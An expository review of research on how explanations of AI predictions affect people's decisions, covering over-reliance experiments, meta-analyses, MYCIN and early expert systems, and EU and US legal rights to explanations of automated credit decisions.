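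In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed each of a model's predictions before seeing it. Those who could see the arithmetic of the two-fact model guessed best, so by that measure this was the best explanation. Yet they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. They should have followed it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

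The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was much too high. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

Two further experiments suggest that people may have been too busy with the figures to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. When people estimated every price before they met the model, those who then saw its arithmetic corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the arithmetic essentially disappeared. Testing only whether users can predict the system would not have revealed this problem.

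### When the advice is wrong

Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had mostly tested explanations with an AI that was far better at the task than the people were. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent, and people with the AI's explained advice 74.6 per cent. The explained advice helped only by bringing people closer to the AI's performance, and they would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

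They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The study had 1,626 participants. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the AI 84 per cent. Together they got 89 per cent when the AI showed only its answer and its confidence, and 88 per cent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further, even when a person had written or selected them.

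On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

People's opinions again differed from the test results. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants found the AI useful when it showed explanations selected by a person and adapted to its confidence, compared with 57 per cent when it showed only its confidence.

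Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted advice. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

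| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The 8 per cent is alarming because the screen contained a clue to the AI's mistakes. It listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and whenever the AI was wrong, the list left out the most important ingredient. Making people think first helped, but they still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

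No group received the AI's suggestions without explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the fall from 49 to 8 per cent came from the explanations and how much from the advice itself. Making people think first didn't significantly improve their results for all the meals combined. When the AI was wrong, thinking first significantly improved the choice of ingredient and replacement together only for participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work.

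This can happen to clinicians too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely three diagnoses were. For some patients, the AI's advice came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

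| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be chance. The heat maps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. A developer looking for faults would probably have recognized this as a warning, but a clinician trying to diagnose a patient may assume the AI has found something in an odd place.

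### Combining the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers often convert each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = difference between the two averages ÷ typical spread of individual results

If results follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means that the average person in the better group scored higher than about 69 per cent of the other group.

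Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. It mattered much more who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

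| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. About 85 per cent of the results in their analysis came from decision tasks, where people chose between fixed options, and these showed a loss. Writing and other creative tasks showed a gain of 0.19, but this came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

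A newer analysis isolates the effect of the explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. People given explained advice did much better than people with no help (effect size 0.52), but only slightly better than people given unexplained advice (0.09). An effect of 0.09 means that the average person given explained advice did better than about 54 per cent of people given unexplained advice.

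Even that may overstate the benefit, because the advantage over unexplained advice was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. The differences between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples from the data were not significant either. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that adding a standard explanation to a prediction does little for the average accuracy of people's classifications. They are weaker evidence about other uses, because Haag excluded studies in which people received explanations only after a task, to learn from them.

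Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers Vaccaro and colleagues had used included conditions where people were told the correct answer after each case. With both explanations and this feedback, the human–AI pair tended to do better than the better partner alone (0.3), though the uncertainty range included no gain. With explanations but no feedback, the pair clearly did worse (−0.31).

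This is plausible, because someone who never finds out when the AI was wrong can't learn what its bad explanations look like. But none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and comparing across them could mislead. In the beer and book experiments, participants got feedback after every review, and the pairs did better than either partner alone both with and without explanations. Feedback may therefore help people work with an AI whether or not it explains itself.

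### Task, expertise and the cost of checking

If average effects are near zero, a designer needs to know what distinguishes the experiments where explanations helped. One factor is the task, because an explanation can improve a decision only if the person has something to add, such as the officer's knowledge that the applicant starts a new job in March. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies, on spotting deceptive text and judging the tone of reviews, to estimate how well people could have done if they had made the best possible use of the information they had. They could have been roughly 10 and 15 per cent more accurate, respectively, than they were with the AI's prediction alone, mostly by making better use of the text. In the deception study, all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions.

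An expert can recognize a bad reason that a novice would accept, but may already know everything in a good one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5, which was not a significant further gain. The surgeons could already see the scan, so a map of the areas that influenced the AI's prediction may have added little. In another study in the review, with 118 participants, counterfactual images did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those participants were not experts, so the result may not hold for radiologists.

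The effort of checking an AI's answer probably explains more of the results than either. Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance because most don't help a person verify the answer. Highlighted words in a review show what the AI relied on, but the person still has to read the whole review to know whether the verdict is right. By contrast, anyone can check a proposed sudoku solution much faster than they could find one.

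In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with 731 people and a simulated AI that helped them find the way out of mazes. Whether explanations reduced over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn by being right. An explanation that was easy to check reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, but on easy mazes people could check the AI's answer almost as quickly without an explanation. This suggests that people who ignore an explanation are often making a reasonable choice about their time, not just being careless.

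It also fits evidence from tasks other than mazes. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which participants often spent little time on the explanations. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some clinicians need a substantial amount of time to understand a model well enough to build trust in it. A bank that gives its officer four minutes per application would do better to show him the payroll record beside the salary the model used than to show him a chart of forty variables. He can compare the record and the salary in seconds, and the bank shouldn't expect him to spend three of his four minutes on the chart.

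### Teaching people to do better

An explanation might also leave people more capable once they stop using the system. Donald Michie made this a standard for machine learning in 1988. His weakest criterion requires only that a program improve its predictions as it sees more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols. The "ultra-strong" criterion requires it to teach this to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied the same data alone.

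The comparison with studying alone makes this a demanding test, because people learn something from almost any set of examples. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran the test in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, using a program called Metagol. It learned a rule about how several things were related, much as a grandparent is the parent of a parent. Participants could not work out the rule from the examples, but they could apply it correctly to new cases when given Metagol's definition. In another experiment in the same paper, people's understanding depended on how complex a program was and on whether its intermediate concepts had meaningful names.

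A learned rule can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people to play a simple game using rules that a program had learned. Compared with learning without help, the rules led to better play when they were short enough to take in and saved work when applied, and to significantly worse play when they failed these conditions. The experiment supports Michie's human window, at least for small games.

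The most ambitious attempt so far is *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, in which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked with four grandmasters. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to a way of choosing moves. To select which of these concepts to show the grandmasters, they taught each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and kept those that improved its choices. They also removed concepts that already appeared to be common in human games.

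The grandmasters solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved, but four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice, and success on selected positions may not carry over to tournament games. Still, the trial comes closer to Michie's criterion than a test of satisfaction would, because it measures how well people afterwards solve positions they have not seen.

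A bank could use the same design. After an officer had worked with the program for a month, the bank could have him decide twenty old applications without it, then compare his results with those of a colleague who had spent the month reading the same files and their outcomes.

### Papers without people, and readers without people

Few researchers run any of these tests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability With Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 18,254 papers about explainability or interpretability, 128, or 0.7 per cent, had tested an explanation with people. The search may have missed some, even with a librarian's help, and not every paper needs such a test. A paper that presents a faster way to calculate Shapley values doesn't need one if the method gives the same values, but a paper that calls its method understandable does, because that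 is a claim about people.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, which makes simulated readers attractive. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes training a program on the same information a participant would see, then measuring how well it answers the question the participant would face, such as what the model will predict or whether the model has a certain fault. If the program can't learn to answer from the explanations, people probably can't either. In three kinds of task, the simulations identified explanations that did help people.

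The method is better at ruling out explanations than at approving them, because a program that has seen thousands of examples may find a faint pattern that no person would notice. It also doesn't get bored or assume that the AI is right. In the carbohydrate experiment, a trained program could have learned to look for the missing ingredient in the list, but people given the same list mostly followed the AI.

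Language models seem closer to people because they read the same text and need no special training. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 as the reader of their neuron descriptions. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores from this kind of test to choices in the pipeline that produces them. A researcher comparing two explanation methods therefore has to keep the rest of the pipeline the same.

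Language models can also predict how people will rate explanations. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations from 206 people and had language models predict them. After extra training on such ratings, the models picked the correct level out of three up to 85 per cent of the time. A design team could use these predictions to catch an obviously confusing letter before showing it to people.

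However, it automates the measure that has proved least reliable. People in these experiments liked explanations that did not improve their decisions, and a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would recommend the same explanations. A language model could replace a trial of decisions only if it made the same mistakes as people, at about the same rate and for the same explanations. Developers could test this by having models repeat a finished experiment, such as the one with the apartments, and checking whether those shown the arithmetic also overlook the third bathroom. The experiment should not be in the models' training data, since they might otherwise reproduce the published result.

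Until a simulation has passed such a test for a similar task, the bank can use it to discard bad drafts of the applicant's letter, then try the rest on people. If thirty applicants read a letter and then say what salary they would need, their answers will quickly reveal a misleading sentence. Testing the officer's screen takes longer, because the bank has to include some wrong advice and wait to see whether he still opens the explanations at the end of a busy afternoon.

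## Giving explanations in working systems and under the law

MYCIN's builders meant from the start to test it on hospital wards, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, they never did. They retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978, although studies had shown that it made excellent decisions.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

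Chaput and colleagues write that weak explanations were a significant reason people abandoned expert systems. They add that physicians avoided MYCIN although they did not dispute the quality of its diagnoses. The dates don't fit this account well, because the paper cited for the abandonment is from 1985, when companies were still eagerly building expert systems. Physicians also never used MYCIN routinely, so few of them had the chance to be discouraged by it.

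*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, written by MYCIN's builders, gives more mundane reasons why physicians did not use the program. The builders had evidence that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but most physicians seemed satisfied with their choices and so had little reason to consult a program. Anyone who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The builders considered linking the machines but lacked the resources, and the research computer that ran MYCIN was not reliable enough for a hospital.

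Other reasons had nothing to do with users. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, funding to extend the program was hard to find, and the researchers preferred to address its weaknesses in a new system. Once they stopped updating MYCIN, it quickly became outdated. Within five years, a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections, and MYCIN had no information about these drugs.

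Poor explanation is not among these barriers. The builders firmly believed that explanations were crucial for acceptance, and that earlier statistical programs had failed largely because they lacked them. But they acknowledged that they were relying on intuition and could not prove this without a controlled study in a clinic. MYCIN's history shows that a program needed more than the ability to explain itself to get into use. We can't tell from it whether explanations were necessary, because physicians never had the chance to reject MYCIN for explaining itself badly.

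The builders designed ONCOCIN, a chemotherapy advice program, around the clinic's routine. They first studied how information moved through the clinic, then showed people mock-ups of the screen and revised them until everyone was satisfied. Using the program took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced the paper record of the visit that physicians already had to fill in. While the physician typed, a second program worked out the treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready by the time she finished. The clinic began limited use in May 1981. The team continued its research on explanation, but most of its changes to get ONCOCIN into the clinic concerned time and typing.

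### What kept other expert systems in use

The computer manufacturer DEC used an expert system, R1 (later XCON), to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that it handled more than 97 per cent of orders for one family of machines. They credit it with faster, more accurate and more consistent results, and don't mention explanation among its benefits. The system grew from about 750 rules to about 3,500 and took more than 50 person-years to develop. It needed a great deal of maintenance, which remained expensive, though DEC found the expense well worth it.

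Bobrow and colleagues remark that a system that slows experts down "has only negative value". The developers of the Dipmeter Advisor, a geological program, had to rebuild it because the first version was too slow.

In *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995), Grandon Gill traced about a hundred early systems and found that only about a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others had failed because users had not accepted them, developers had left, the change from development to maintenance had gone badly, or the company had new priorities. Technical and economic problems were less often the cause.

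Poor explanations may well have been one reason users did not accept some of these systems, so Chaput and colleagues could be partly right, but the evidence doesn't support giving explanation a leading role. The missing knowledge that made MYCIN's explanations thin also made its rules hard for other people to change. If that was common, the lack of recorded reasons may have harmed expert systems more by making them hard to maintain than by disappointing their users.

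### Who gets the explanations in an organization

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organizations. Engineers used most of the deployed explanation methods to find faults in their own models, and few of the methods reached the people whom the models' decisions affected. The obstacles to wider use included the time it took to compute an explanation and the need for a specialist to judge whether it made sense. MYCIN's explanations had also started as a debugging aid, with a command that Shortliffe added.

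Engineers can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use either a popular package for Shapley values or a readable type of model, and then surveyed 197 more. They had planted faults in the data, for example by replacing some people's ages with the average, 38, so that the model associated that age with a high income. One participant noticed the odd effect of being 38, couldn't explain it, and accepted it because the chart clearly showed it. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts meant. An organization that gives explanations only to its engineers therefore can't assume they will find faults.

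In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI tools' results often conflicted with the radiologists' judgments, and the tools gave no explanation. Only one department consistently used the results, and its radiologists took the trouble to work out how the tool's findings related to their own.

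Duke University's hospital deployed a deep-learning model for detecting sepsis without relying on explanations of its predictions. In *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"*, Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2020) describe how nurses monitored the model's warnings and telephoned the physicians, who were free to disagree. This worked because the hospital could spare nurses to make the calls, whereas a bank that automatically refuses thousands of small loans has nobody in that role.

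### A phone contract for ten euros

People outside an organization depend more on the law for an explanation. The EU's leading case concerns an Austrian woman, CK, who wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused her because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her uncreditworthy.

She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm gave her a score and told her that certain facts about her had equal weight. But the score suggested her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

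An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this information, the expert thought the firm should also list scores calculated the same way in the six months before and after hers. All of this would be very useful to an auditor.

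The Court of Justice reasoned from CK's need to give her view of the decision and contest it. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. A firm also can't use a model's complexity as a reason not to explain it.

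The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. The bank's letter about the 1500 salary is an example. But the ruling also requires that the person can understand which of her data the firm used. If the bank's model also used her postcode, a letter that mentioned only her salary could be true and still not meet this requirement.

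The word "actually" makes fidelity a legal requirement. A reconstruction like those produced by Wick and Thompson's REX would not meet it, even if its argument were sensible. But an explanation that CK can read is usually too short for her to verify. She could use her separate right to see her own data to find a wrong date of birth, but not a false description of the model.

If a firm believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled this out. Under the procedure, the technical details reach somebody who may be able to check them. A firm can avoid this check by claiming no secret and sending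 a false explanation, unless the customer complains or the authority investigates. The Court interprets EU law and, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), doesn't decide the case itself, so CK's dispute went back to Austria.

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under this part of the GDPR.

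### The AI Act's right to an explanation, and its dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly closes this gap. Article 86 covers decisions that an organization makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person is involved in the decision. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

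It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU's amendment to the Act came into force and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses.

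| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties for high-risk uses such as credit assessment (Chapter III, Sections 1–3) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

Article 86 kept its application date because it is not in Chapter III. Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* shows that it is in a later section on remedies. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since August.

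Article 86 may be of little practical use yet. The rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use before the new date unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. Read literally, this frees the bank from Article 86 for any loan model it uses today. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the amendment's preamble explains it mainly as a grace period for companies selling AI systems, not as a limit on the rights of people affected by them. Organizations' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved is also postponed, so an applicant might not know she has anything to ask about.

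BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization, argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also govern Article 86. That seems reasonable, because both rights are meant to help people challenge decisions. BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers recognize breaches of the Act, such as biased data or poor validation. A letter to an applicant is poorly suited to that purpose. An applicant can't tell from one refusal how a model treats thousands of other people, and a bank that included the evidence would be sending the kind of document the Court found unsuitable.

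### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. A statement that she failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough.

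The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, even when an applicant can't see how those reasons relate to repaying a loan. To choose the main reasons from a scoring system, it suggests looking for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These methods are meant for points-based scorecards, but Shapley values allow the same comparisons. In the bank's small loan model, both comparisons identify the applicant's income as the reason, and both avoid the misleading comparison with somebody who has neither advantage.

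The notice can still be much less useful than the bank's letter, because under the commentary a lender may write only "income", without saying that it was too low or how much would have been enough.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, applied them to AI. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that a lender had to give precise reasons even if its model was too opaque for the lender to identify them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders could not rely on ticking reasons on a sample form if none of the listed reasons was accurate.

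The CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a Circular 2026-03 with much the same message in May 2026. This report may be mistaken, because the number and contents are so close to those of the withdrawn circular, and lenders shouldn't rely on it without finding the 2026 circular itself.

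A more definite change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amended rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. None of the three changes Cooley lists concerns the notice of reasons. An applicant can therefore still learn that a lender refused her because of where she lives, but under Regulation B she can no longer challenge that practice just by showing that it hurts one ethnic group more than another.

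### Duties to a person and duties to an auditor

These laws create two kinds of duty, with different readers. In December 2026 the main ones are:

| Duty | Reader | What the reader should get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation | Person affected | A concise account of how the system used her data | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies on paper |
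| Regulation B notice | Refused applicant | The specific main reasons | Applies |
| GDPR trade-secret procedure | Authority or court | The information the firm wants to protect | Applies |
| AI Act documentation and logs | Regulators and assessors | Technical documents and automatic records | From December 2027 for credit |

Article 77 of the AI Act also gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to documentation. The amended article requires the documentation to be in accessible language and a machine-readable format, so both officials and programs should be able to use it. But the article covers only documents that exist because of the Act, and most of those aren't compulsory for credit systems until December 2027.

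An auditing program could check the decision from the bank's stored record, but the record alone would not give the applicant the explanation the Court described. The clear letter might satisfy her, but if the bank had deleted version 4.2 of the model, it could not later prove that the letter described what the model had done. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK was short and simple but, unlike a formula, didn't account for the result.

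The duties can also fall on different companies. If the bank buys its loan model from a software firm, the AI Act will require the firm to write the technical documentation and the bank to answer the applicant. The firm could give regulators thousands of accurate pages and still leave the bank unable to tell her why it refused her. Before buying the model, the bank should ask the firm to produce a letter for one refused application, then check that letter by running the model again with the higher salary.
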